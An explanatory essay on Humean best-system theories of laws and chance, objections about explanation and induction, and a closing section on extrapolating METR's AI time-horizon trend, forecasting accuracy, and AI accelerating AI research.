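On this view, toss 501 has an 80% chance of landing heads because the best system gives it that chance, and the coin needs no hidden tendency. Chances can also differ from frequencies. If 803 tosses had landed heads, the best system might still use 80%, because the rounder number is simpler and fits almost as well. And if a richer world contained only one atom of some isotope, the proportion of those atoms that decayed within an hour would be either 0 or 1, but a theory covering all atoms could still give this one a 30% chance of decaying in that time.

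Lewis thought that chances should guide belief. Suppose someone knows that the chance of *A* is *x* and has no evidence that bears on *A* in any other way. Then they should believe *A* to degree *x*. He called this the Principal Principle. If *C* is a reasonable person's prior, it can be written as

*C*(*A* | the chance of *A* is *x*, and *E*) = *x*,

where *E* is any admissible evidence. Records of earlier tosses are admissible. A reliable time traveller's report that toss 501 landed tails is not, and anyone who hears it should expect tails whatever the chance was.

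Lewis said he could see "dimly but well enough" why Humean chances deserve this role, as Loewer recalls in *The package deal account of laws and properties (PDA)*. The coin world suggests a reason. Someone who knows that the best system contains the 80% law also knows that about 800 of the 1,000 tosses land heads. If they have no idea which ones, 80% is a sensible degree of belief for each toss. This argument treats the tosses as exchangeable, which is an assumption about tosses nobody has seen. But people who think of chance as a basic tendency in the coin have a harder time explaining why that tendency should affect anyone's beliefs.

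Humean chances also, oddly, depend partly on the future. Suppose 400 of the first 500 tosses landed heads. The 80% law gives a chance of 0.2⁵⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁵⁰, that the other 500 will all land tails. By the Principal Principle, someone certain of the law should believe in this future to that degree. But if it happened, only 400 of the 1,000 tosses would land heads, and the 80% law would not be in the best system. So that person's degree of belief in this future should be exactly zero.

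Lewis called this contradiction the "big bad bug". It disappears if people match their beliefs to a slightly different chance, as he proposed in 1994, drawing on suggestions by Michael Thau and Ned Hall. Let *T* be the complete theory of chance for a world and *P* the chances it gives. The new rule is

*C*(*A* | *T*) = *P*(*A* | *T*).

People who are certain of *T* should therefore match their confidence in *A* to the probability that *T* gives *A*, conditional on *T* being true. The run of 500 tails now has a probability of zero, because it is inconsistent with *T*. The probability for the next toss is still almost exactly 80%, since one more tail would hardly ever change which system is best.

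This repair works, but the oddity remains. Two philosophers tried to keep Lewis's mosaic and avoid the contradiction by denying that there are any real facts about chance. Briggs (2009), in *The big bad bug bites anti-realists about chance*, argues that this cannot succeed because the problem comes from the mosaic. A gambler who has watched 500 tosses still can't work out the chance from them alone, because he must also predict the other 500.

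### A perfect theory with one axiom

Lewis noticed that an invented word could undermine his account. Let *F* be a predicate that applies to everything in the actual world and to nothing in any other possible world. The system whose only axiom is "Everything is *F*" is true, and hardly any system could be simpler. It is also as strong as a system can be, because it rules out every possible world except the actual one. Every true generalisation follows from it, so if it is the best system, they all count as laws, including the one about gold spheres. Someone could do the same in the coin world by inventing a name for the exact sequence of 1,000 results.

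Lewis answered that the basic terms of a competing system must refer to perfectly natural properties, such as mass and charge. *F* is not one of these properties. If we translate "Everything is *F*" into terms for perfectly natural properties, it becomes a complete description of the world, which is far from simple.

Van Fraassen saw a difficulty in this answer, and Loewer develops it. Suppose physicists find a true final theory that is simpler and more informative than any rival. If its basic terms don't refer to perfectly natural properties, it might look clumsy when translated into terms that do, and a different theory might then count as the best. On Lewis's account, that other theory would give the laws. Physicists could know every particular fact about the universe, have the best theory by all their own standards, and still be wrong about which truths are laws. Lewis could reply that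 the truth may always escape even the best methods. But much of his account's appeal was that it used physicists' own criteria, so it is strange that a theory could meet those criteria best and still be wrong about the laws.

Lewis's restriction may also be unnecessary. Urbaniak and Leuridan (2018) argue in *Challenging Lewis's challenge to the best system account of lawhood* that the account can deal with the problem without natural properties.

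### Whether the standards are ours

The coin world also shows how the choice of laws can depend on how much someone values simplicity. Lewis considered this the worst problem for his account. If people ask where the standards of simplicity and strength come from, he wrote, "the answer may seem to be that they come from us". He imagined an idealist who concludes that people could change the laws of nature by changing how they think.

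This conclusion doesn't follow. As Guo explains in *Can Humeans be Scientific Realists?*, the standards affect only which true regularities count as laws, not whether those regularities are true. If everyone in the coin world came to prefer very short theories, the 80% law might no longer count as a law, but the results of the tosses would not change.

Lewis also hoped that one system would be best by any reasonable standard. Something like this happens in the coin world, where the chance law is best over a wide range of weights. Nobody knows whether it happens in our world. Lewis first proposed that if several systems tied, only the statements they shared would be laws. Guo reports that Loewer now thinks ties are almost inevitable and would say that a statement is a law only relative to a system.

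Another objection is that scientists don't use these standards in the way the account requires. John Roberts points out that they have no practice of choosing among systems they already take to be true. They do weigh simplicity against closeness of fit when they fit a curve to data, but they do this to find out what is true.

He and Tim Maudlin also object that the account counts too many facts as laws. For example, entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, generally increases. Physicists usually explain this by the very orderly state in which the universe began. That state may seem to be a starting condition and not a law, but adding a description of it to a system would provide a great deal of information while making the system only slightly more complex. Loewer accepts that some statements about starting conditions should count as laws. That seems reasonable for a Humean, who has no independent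 test of lawhood that would rule them out.

### Systems for each science, for physics and for prediction

Several philosophers have revised the account so that it no longer needs perfectly natural properties. The table compares Lewis's version with three of the revisions.

| Version | Terms a system may use | What makes a system best | What is wrong with "Everything is *F*" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | Terms for perfectly natural properties | The balance of simplicity, strength and fit | *F* is not a perfectly natural property |
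| Cohen and Callender | The basic terms of a particular science | A balance that suits the needs of that science | *F* is not a basic term of any actual science |
| Loewer | Any terms, judged together with the theory | The standards of fundamental physics | Nobody could extract useful information from it |
| Dorst | Terms for properties people can detect in time to use them | Usefulness for prediction | Nobody could discover in time that something is *F* |

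Jonathan Cohen and Craig Callender define laws relative to particular sciences. On their view, as Backmann and Reutlinger explain in *Better Best Systems*, a true generalisation is a law of a science if it belongs to the best system that uses that science's own predicates. Ecologists can thus have laws about predators and prey, although a definition of "predator" in terms of particles would be enormously long. On Lewis's version, a generalisation about predators is a law only if it follows from the best system for fundamental physics.

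*Special Sciences, Conspiracy and the Better Best System Account of Lawhood* (Callender and Cohen, 2010) discusses a worry about such laws. Rabbits and foxes consist of particles that follow the laws of physics, so it may seem that an ecological law could also hold only through a remarkable coincidence, the "conspiracy" of the title. A Humean can reply that both sciences summarise the same mosaic in different words, and that no law in either makes anything happen. The approach is too permissive, however, because its definition of a law allows a science with *F* or "grue" among its basic terms. Cohen and Callender can say that such a science would not interest anybody, but then they rely on people's interests to exclude these predicates, much as Lewis relied on natural properties.

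Loewer chooses the terms and the theory together, in what he calls a package deal. He considers every pair of a language and a true theory stated in it. The winning pair best meets the standards of fundamental physics, which include simplicity, informativeness and explaining a wide range of things. The laws are generalisations that follow from the winning theory, and the fundamental properties are the ones its basic terms refer to. Loewer also requires a theory to be informative about questions that scientists can ask in their present language or in one that develops rationally from it. This requirement excludes "Everything is *F*", because that axiom would not help anyone answer such questions, for example by calculating the orbit of Mars.

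This avoids the mismatch between the physicists' best theory and Lewis's, because there is no independent list of natural properties that the theory could fail to match. But Guo finds a new difficulty. If human standards help to select the fundamental properties as well as the laws, then what exists may seem to depend partly on us. Most scientists think that electrons exist and have their charge regardless of anyone's standards. Lewis avoids this difficulty because he takes the natural properties as given before anyone looks for a theory.

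Dorst, in *Toward a Best Predictive System Account of Laws of Nature*, asks why people should want an efficient summary of everything. He imagines someone lost in a maze who can have only one piece of information. The total number of left and right turns on the way out might be a neat summary for somebody looking down on the maze, but the person inside needs directions that depend on what they can see at each turn.

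A summary of the coin world can have the same fault. "Exactly 800 tosses land heads" leaves about 2⁷¹⁷ possible records, so completing the record takes 717 more digits, compared with 722 for the chance law. If the summary takes no more digits to state than the chance law, it does slightly better on the measure used earlier. But it doesn't give the chance that the next toss lands heads, and someone could deduce the result of that toss from it only by knowing the other 999 results.

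Dorst therefore proposes that the laws belong to the system that is most useful to creatures like us for making predictions. Such a system gives detailed information about how many kinds of thing change, works the same way wherever and whenever people use it, and relies on facts that people can find out. Newton's second law, *F* = *ma*, would be useless if the force also depended on the number of particles in the universe. Physicists could predict radioactive decay perfectly if they attributed to some atoms the property of being due to decay in four minutes, but they could detect this property only by waiting four minutes. Dorst also includes simplicity because people find simple theories easier to apply and correct.

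This explains some features of actual laws that would be luck on Lewis's account. For instance, physicists can generally calculate what a system will do from its present state, without knowing its history. An efficient summary of the whole universe might instead have linked events a million years apart. Quantum physics is harder to fit because it connects distant particles. Dorst answers that people can't always get everything they want in one theory, and that these connections are so fragile that they seldom affect what people need to predict.

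Dorst's version is the most helpful of the three for thinking about forecasts, but it doesn't give forecasters a way to identify the laws. It defines laws by how well a system would serve people over the whole mosaic, and *How to be Humean* points out that a theorist never starts with a full description of the mosaic. Dorst also admits that his requirements do not exclude "grue", because anyone can find out today whether an emerald is grue.

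## Can laws that only summarise explain events or support predictions?

A pinch of table salt turns a gas flame yellow because hot sodium gives off yellow light. Most people would say the flame had to turn yellow because there is a law about sodium. On Lewis's best-system account, that law is part of the best summary of everything that happens, including this flame, so it cannot have made the flame turn yellow. Critics argue that such a law neither explains the flame's colour nor gives anyone a reason to expect the next one to be yellow.

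### Laws that govern

Most of the critics believe in governing laws, which exist in addition to events and make them happen as they do. Few modern defenders of this idea mention God, but Loewer (2019), in *Humean Laws and Explanation*, traces it to the seventeenth century, when Descartes and Newton thought of laws as describing how God moves matter.

The Australian philosopher David Armstrong, along with Fred Dretske and Michael Tooley, took a law to be a relation between properties. On his view a property is a universal, a single thing wholly present in everything that has it. Let *F* be the property of being a flame with sodium in it and *G* the property of burning yellow. The law is then

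*N*(*F*, *G*),

where *N* is a relation of necessitation. If *F* and *G* stand in this relation, every *F* is guaranteed to be *G*. Armstrong thought that they might not have stood in it, so there are possible worlds with the same properties and different laws.

Lewis joked that a relation doesn't get the power to necessitate from its name, any more than a man gets mighty biceps from being called Armstrong. Hildebrand's *Non-Humean theories of natural necessity* describes the usual answer, which is to define *N* as the relation that provides the guarantee. This is legitimate, because any theory has to specify what its basic terms do. But people who give this answer still need evidence that such a relation exists.

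Tim Maudlin does without the relation and treats laws as basic. He writes, "My analysis of laws is no analysis at all". Brian Ellis instead locates the necessity in the nature of things. He thinks electrons repel each other by their nature, and that a particle without this disposition would not be an electron.

Hildebrand points out that Humeans and their opponents tend to agree about which laws there are. Both can accept Schrödinger's equation, for example. A Humean thinks it is a law because of what happens, and a believer in governing laws thinks things happen as they do because it is a law.

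### The charge of circularity

Dretske compared a generalisation with explanatory power to a chair made of "a breath of air". That every salted flame burns yellow, he thought, does not explain why this one does. Armstrong and Maudlin added that a Humean who says otherwise is arguing in a circle. With an example from Lange (2023), in *A new circularity in explanations by Humean laws of nature*, the argument runs:

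1. The fact that this salted flame burns yellow helps to explain why it is a law that all salted flames burn yellow.
2. That law helps to explain why this flame burns yellow.
3. If *A* helps to explain *B*, and *B* helps to explain *C*, then *A* helps to explain *C*.
4. So the fact that this flame burns yellow helps to explain itself (from 1, 2 and 3).
5. But no fact helps to explain itself.

People who think laws govern events reject step 1, because they think the law does not depend on the flames. A Humean can hardly reject it, since on the best-system account the flames are part of what makes the law a law. Duguid (2021), in *Lawful Humean explanations are not circular*, notes the further problem that, by the same reasoning, charged particles that repel each other a century from now help to explain why two of them do so today.

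Loewer answers that "explain" has two senses. A scientific explanation typically connects an event with its causes and a law, as in "the balloon burst because the air in it got hot". A metaphysical explanation states what a fact consists in. For instance, the air has its temperature because its molecules have a certain average energy. The flame explains the law metaphysically, while the law explains the flame scientifically, so step 3 does not link the two explanations.

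Duguid illustrates the difference between metaphysical and scientific explanations with old London birth records, in which boys outnumbered girls every year for 82 years. Someone who knew the position of every particle in the city could explain this metaphysically by adding up the births, but the pattern would still look like a fluke. The biologist R. A. Fisher's scientific explanation is that natural selection favours having slightly more boys because they are more likely to die before growing up.

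The American philosopher Marc Lange replied in 2013 that the two kinds of explanation are connected. For example, a rise in temperature scientifically explains why a balloon burst, and the temperature consists in the motion of the molecules, so their motion also scientifically explains why it burst. If this holds generally, explaining events by laws that only summarise them is circular after all.

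Loewer answers that the principle works for the balloon because the molecules help to cause the burst, while Humean laws cause nothing. Duguid adds that a Humean law explains a flame by placing it in a pattern that covers many flames. If we break the law down into individual flames, we lose the pattern and therefore the explanation. This is a good answer to the 2013 argument.

Lange's newer argument avoids mixing the two kinds of explanation. The flame's burning yellow helps to make the generalisation a law and not just an accidental truth. Being a law gives the generalisation its power to explain the flame. Both links are metaphysical, and few philosophers deny that such links can be chained, so the flame helps to give the generalisation the power to explain that same flame. Lange compares this circularity with using induction to defend induction.

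A Humean can accept this result and deny that it is a problem. A runner's time counts towards the average for a marathon, and we can still use the average to show that the time was ordinary. But the average doesn't explain why the runner took four hours, and Lange would say that Humean laws are no better. Duguid writes that they "are not responsible for anything!" For Lange, something that isn't responsible for an event doesn't explain it. Lange and the Humean now disagree mainly about what counts as an explanation, and it is hard to see what could settle that.

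Hicks (2020), in *Breaking the explanatory circle*, rejects step 2 instead. On this view, the brewer's use of a lot of hops fully explains why a beer is bitter. The law that heavily hopped beers are bitter explains why the hops explain the bitterness. It works like a rule of inference rather than a premise.

The circularity might return one level up, because the bitter beer still helps to make the law. Hicks replies that explanations contain contrasts, and that two explanations can be chained only if their contrasts match. The law explains why the hops account for the bitterness *rather than merely accompanying it*, and the beer is bitter in both cases. The beer's being bitter *rather than not* explains only why the generalisation is true rather than false. Lange answers that, on the best-system account, each further instance also gives the law more to cover, which helps to make it a law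 rather than an accident. That seems right, although one beer would add very little.

Jandrić and Jovanović Kozlowski (2023), in *Transitivity and Humeanism about Laws*, also try to revive the circularity objection, by contrasting the event with some fact outside the mosaic. Their argument is less persuasive because nobody who asks why something is a law has that contrast in mind.

| Who | What they reject | What they have to accept |
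|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Maudlin | Events help to make laws what they are | Something exists besides events and makes them conform |
| Loewer, Duguid | A metaphysical explanation and a scientific one always form a chain | Laws explain events without producing them |
| Hicks | Laws explain events | Only causes explain events, and laws explain why they do |

Governing laws may not explain much either. Loewer finds it absurd to say that a law causes events, since another law would then have to connect it with its effects. Hildebrand describes a poker player who sees the dealer deal himself a royal flush and concludes that a demon arranged it to make her lose. The demon would account for the hand, but its wishes are at least as puzzling as the hand. Hildebrand thinks Maudlin's laws have a similar problem, because the idea of a basic law doesn't imply that it will produce regularities rather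 than a jumble. Armstrong's laws do better here, since a relation between two properties covers every case in which they occur.

### Whether a regularity without a governing law is a coincidence

A sailor can rely on a barometer without knowing why it works, so Humean laws might support predictions even if they explain nothing. Armstrong disagreed, arguing that if nothing makes events regular, past regularity is no guide to what comes next. He proposed that people reason in two steps. They first infer a law that salt in a flame necessitates yellow burning, because this best explains why all observed salted flames have burned yellow. They then deduce that the next salted flame will be yellow. He said a Humean cannot take the first step, because "all salted flames are yellow" only repeats the observations and adds a claim about other flames, which does not explain what was observed.

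The British philosopher John Foster made the same case about gravity. He argued that bodies could have behaved in endless other ways, so it would be "an astonishing coincidence" if they had always behaved in the same way for no reason. Laurence BonJour argued in 1998 that we can know by thought alone that a long, steady record probably has some explanation other than chance. He thought the most likely explanation was a real regularity in the world, something more than a constant conjunction.

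Suppose someone has salted 100 flames, and all of them burned yellow. The table compares four hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Chance of 100 yellow flames | Chance that the next is yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Each flame has a 50% chance of being yellow | About 1 in 10³⁰ | 50% |
| A governing law makes every flame yellow | 100% | 100% |
| Every flame is yellow, and nothing makes it so | 100% | 100% |
| A governing law makes the first 100 flames yellow, and each later one has a 50% chance | 100% | 50% |

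Foster is right to dismiss pure chance. Even someone who began by thinking it a million times more likely than any of the other three hypotheses would have to reject it given the record. But those three all predicted the record perfectly, so only their priors can give us a reason to prefer one over another.

Foster would say that the third hypothesis deserves a very low prior probability, because so few of the possible histories without governing laws are regular. That follows if every such history is equally probable, but Loewer replies that nobody has to assume this. Equal weighting is also what left the eleventh loaf with a 1/2 chance of nourishing after ten good ones, and a Humean may reasonably give regular histories more weight. Weighting all possible governing laws equally would likewise make simple ones improbable, because most possible laws are not simple. Loewer finds it just as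 astonishing that the actual world has laws that people can systematise.

Beebee (2011), in *Necessary connections and the problem of induction*, raises the possibility in the last row. A necessary connection between *F* and *G* that has held *so far* would explain the flames already seen equally well. Inferring from this that the connection holds for all time requires induction, which Armstrong was trying to justify.

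Armstrong's own view counts against the answer that a necessary connection cannot end. He held that *F* and *G* might never have been connected, and he allowed that different laws might hold in different cosmic epochs. Beebee imagines a God who glues the two properties together for a few billion years and then removes the glue.

Foster objects that a law that stops holding at a particular moment is more mysterious than one that never stops, because something would have to be special about that moment. Beebee points out that "so far" leaves open whether the connection will ever end, so it doesn't specify a moment. Foster's sense of mystery also can't count against a sceptic, since people find a change in the laws puzzling only because they already expect the laws to continue.

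Foster's preference is still sensible for people who aren't trying to refute a sceptic, but a Humean can share it by giving a higher prior probability to patterns that don't change on a particular date. *Necessarily the old riddle* agrees with Beebee, and argues that necessary connections might be limited in time and so do not support inferences about future cases.

The objection also applies to Ellis, whose view only moves the uncertainty from what electrons will do to which things are electrons. He holds that electrons cannot change their behaviour and remain electrons, but the next particle that seems to be an electron may be what Beebee calls a "schmelectron", a particle of an unknown kind that behaves quite differently. Two kinds of thing can be mistaken for one, as jadeite and nephrite were. Similarly, if we insist that bread that fails to nourish isn't bread, we still don't know whether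 the next loaf will be bread.

Beebee concludes that both sides are in the same boat. Bhogal, in *Induction and the Glue of the World*, disagrees, although he is a Humean himself. He grants that neither side can convince a sceptic, but he thinks that Humeans also have trouble by their own standards. His argument is roughly this:

1. If nothing would explain a pattern even if it held generally, people should not expect it to extend beyond the observed cases, unless they have special information that it will.
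2. Humeans think that nothing would explain the most general regularities in the world.
3. Humeans have no such special information.
4. So they should not expect observed regularities to extend to the most general ones.

A Humean would then not be justified in inferring that energy is always conserved from the fact that it has been so far. People who believe that laws govern events avoid this problem, because they think the law explains why energy has been conserved.

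Bhogal supports his first premise with examples. Between 2000 and 2009 the divorce rate in Maine closely followed the amount of margarine Americans ate, and nobody should expect this correlation to last. He also adapts Galen Strawson's thought experiment about a computer screen that plays a film for five minutes and then gives every pixel a random colour. Someone who knows this and has watched for two minutes should expect three more minutes of film and then random colours.

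These examples are convincing, but in each, people know something that counts against the pattern. They know that the pixels will be random, or that anyone who compares enough statistics will find two that match by luck. Nobody knows anything like this about the conservation of energy. A regularity can lack an explanation without being produced by a random process, as Loewer says in reply to Foster. So Bhogal's first premise looks too strong, and he hopes to show that the most general regularities are an exception to it. His argument does count against Humeans who describe the order of nature as a run of luck, because anyone who believes that should expect the order to end.

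The argument wouldn't undermine most forecasts either. Someone who has seen twenty black ravens can expect the next five to be black, because if all ravens are black, that wider pattern explains why these 25 are.

In *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, Dewar and Weatherall make a related complaint about experiments. Physicists set up a novel situation in one laboratory and claim to learn a law that holds everywhere, and Dewar and Weatherall think Humeans cannot explain why this should work. Dorst's version of the best-system account helps a little, since it counts as laws only generalisations that people can use from where they are, though it doesn't guarantee that any such generalisations exist. But believers in governing laws also have to assume that laboratory findings apply elsewhere, because a governing law could hold in one galaxy and not in the next.

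### What calling something a law commits people to

On the best-system account, whether "salted flames burn yellow" is a law depends partly on flames that nobody has lit yet. Anyone who calls it a law now is therefore making a prediction about those flames. The prediction may be very safe, but it already includes the next flame, so the law cannot be extra evidence that the next flame will be yellow. The evidence is the flames people have seen, together with whatever else they know about sodium.

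Believing in governing laws doesn't improve the evidence for a prediction. Someone who says that *F* necessitates *G* for all time makes the same uncertain prediction about future flames as someone who thinks laws only summarise, and adds a claim about why flames behave as they do.

It is therefore hard to find a forecast that would change if the forecaster came to believe in governing laws. With Jeffreys's prior, drawing a hundred white balls makes it very probable that every ball in the urn is white, whether or not anything makes them white. The new belief might make the forecaster more confident that regularities will last for a very long time, which would change their long-range forecasts. But that change would come from a new prior, which a Humean could also adopt.

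Learning how something works can change a forecast a great deal. Beebee gives the example of someone who asks why emus don't fly and is told that they can't. This may count as an explanation, but it is a poor one, and saying that a law of nature prevents them would be no better. Neither answer helps predict whether a much lighter bird with the same wings could fly. Someone who knows how lift depends on wing size and air speed can work that out, and the calculation is the same for Humeans as for everyone else.

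## Extrapolating measured trends in AI capability

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) often extend a line on a graph, because nobody has a theory of AI, comparable to the theory of lift, from which to calculate what next year's systems will be able to do. The best-known graph comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It shows each system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes.

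### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins by timing people on tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes a set of 228 tasks, mostly in software, such as writing a function or training a program to classify data. People typically make about four attempts at each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, the square root of 1 × 4. METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate for each.

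Each AI system then tries the tasks several times, and a program marks the results. METR fits a logistic curve to each system's results. If *p* is the system's chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* minutes, the curve is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*.

A higher *α* means a more capable system, and a higher *β* means that its chance of success falls faster as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is 1/2. This happens when log₂ *t* = *α*/*β*. If a system has a five-hour horizon and *β* is 0.6, its predicted chance of success is 80% on a one-hour task and 35% on a ten-hour task.

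Finally, METR plots the logarithm of the horizons against the systems' release dates and fits a straight line. A straight line on this scale means that horizons double at regular intervals. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR calculates the horizons without using release dates, so the method does not force the points onto a line.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, though people often misread it as the time a system works alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI systems usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. Two hours is roughly what a new employee would need, and someone who already knew the project would be quicker. The 50% success rate is an average over unlike tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three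 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How much the chosen period matters

METR has revised its estimate of the doubling time twice, and each revision greatly changes a forecast. If horizons double every *d* months, a five-hour horizon becomes 5 × 2^(12/*d*) hours after a year.

| METR's estimate | Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
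|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | about 7 months | 16 hours | 54 hours |
| January 2026, for systems released since 2023 | 4.3 months | 35 hours | 239 hours |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 50 hours | 508 hours |

Much of the difference between the first two rows comes from the choice of period. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196.5 days, or 6.5 months, for its whole record, and 130.8 days for systems since 2023. The choice of tasks matters too, because METR's older, smaller task set gave 165.3 days for the same period since 2023. A long period supplies more data but includes years when companies built AI systems differently. A short period is more relevant to the present, but a few unusual systems can skew the estimate.

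Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had to make this choice when she published a forecast on 14 January 2026. The leading system was then Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours. Extrapolating the trend since 2019 gave slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She suspected that progress had sped up, so she raised her median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

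Cotra withdrew the forecast seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR had estimated the horizon of the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the estimate alone was weak evidence of a jump. She was more impressed that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. By March she expected a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

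Forecasters have also expected too much progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, perhaps to an eight-hour horizon by August. Companies greatly expanded training, as those arguments assumed, but no very large jump followed. He estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with about every 210 days historically. So simply speeding up the old trend would not have been a reliable correction.

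The Forecasting Research Institute ran a wider test, a 2022 tournament whose forecasts it compared with events in 2025. The participants were subject experts and "superforecasters", people with very good records on earlier questions. Four questions covered scores on three AI tests and the date an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to what happened, and experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

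These results are good evidence that a strong general record does not guarantee good forecasts about AI. They are weaker evidence that forecasters will underestimate AI next time, because the four questions were closely related. A single unexpectedly good training method could have made all four forecasts too low.

### Whether an hour means the same thing along the scale

The meaning of a trend in time horizons depends on the graph's vertical scale. The bakery owner got three different forecasts by plotting loaves, their logarithm or seconds per loaf. METR uses human time, which people understand in hours, but a tenfold increase in hours may not always be the same increase in ability.

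Nguyen and Fithian used METR's results for 26 AI systems to test the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty. They let the data determine how difficulty rises with that time. Difficulty for the AI systems was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, and close to METR's assumption elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's graph. Nguyen and Fithian's curves also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did.

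This substantially changes the estimated horizons of some older systems, but the growth is still exponential, which Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute. They also calculated each system's ability directly, without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly matched METR's original points. METR's line may therefore track improving ability well, even where hours are a poor unit for it. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relation between how long a task takes people and how difficult it is should hold beyond the existing tasks, the longest of which take about 30 hours.

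*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) examines errors in the human task times, allowing for failed attempts, small numbers of people and guessed times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

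Both can be true because if every human time is wrong by the same factor, every point on a logarithmic graph moves up or down by the same distance, and the slope stays the same. The error still moves the date at which systems reach a given horizon. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which moves that date by more than four months if the doubling time is 3.6 months, and by more than eight if it is 7. The slope would be wrong if METR had given the harder tasks to more capable people, because long tasks would then look too short, and horizons would have grown faster than the graph shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

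Cotra's more basic doubt is whether very long tasks are really single tasks. Several people can't usefully divide the debugging of one failing test, because each step depends on the last. A month's work is easier to divide, and projects that take years nearly always consist of smaller ones. She compares them to a school exam with a hundred questions, which is really a hundred 30-second tasks. If AI systems could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might manage a far larger project by dividing it among the others.

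Cotra thinks dividing a six-month project into smaller pieces probably won't work fully, since doing it precisely enough might itself take two months. But it could work for many software projects. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring long tasks by how long they would take a team rather than one person. Cotra notes that if this is the better measure, horizons in hours of solo work should start to grow faster than exponentially. The line on METR's graph would then bend upwards even if AI were improving in the same way as before.

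### Benchmarks and work inside companies

METR designs its tasks so that a program can mark them, but a program can't mark the work in most jobs. The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this makes the graph badly misleading about real work. He compares the graph with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI.

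Naam used horizons at 80% success. METR had not measured all the relevant systems, so he estimated their horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For comparable models, his estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as in Google's. For the best system on 1 September, he estimated 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. He found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

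One of the three replies Naam lists to his own argument is that the Epoch index may not be the best basis for the comparison. This is reasonable, but the conversion would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 30 to remove the whole gap. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That might explain why a forecast for the best system looks too high compared with OpenAI's and Google's data, but it cannot explain a gap between OpenAI's models and OpenAI's own records.

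The reply about impossible tasks is better. If 15% of the tasks were impossible as OpenAI's staff set them, a system would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If 25% were impossible, no system could reach 80%, even on tasks that take a few minutes. But a constant share of impossible tasks would lower the horizon without slowing its growth, so this reply does not explain everything Naam found. Researchers may also give AI systems harder work as they improve, which would make their progress look slower than it is.

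METR's own findings support Naam's claim that success on its tasks overstates success in messier work. One report summarised in METR's *Notes* found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed automatic tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, includes tasks that need more judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AI systems to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

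This is a reason not to read a 50-hour horizon on METR's tasks as a forecast that AI will do 50 hours of a person's ordinary work, but it doesn't refute the trend on those tasks.

### When AI speeds up AI research

AI systems now help to build their successors, so the capabilities that forecasters measure can change the speed of the trend.

Small differences in how fast the horizon doubles matter a great deal. Suppose one doubling takes four months. If later doublings take equally long, ten of them take 40 months. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many would fit within the same 40 months, since 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40. No real horizon can become infinite, so something would have to stop this pattern first. But the first three doublings would take 10.8 months instead of 12, a difference that noisy measurements could easily hide, so a forecaster with only a few data points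 could not tell which pattern they belonged to.

In November 2026 METR published the most detailed outside study of whether AI is speeding up AI research. Its staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing researchers and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably contributed in late 2025.

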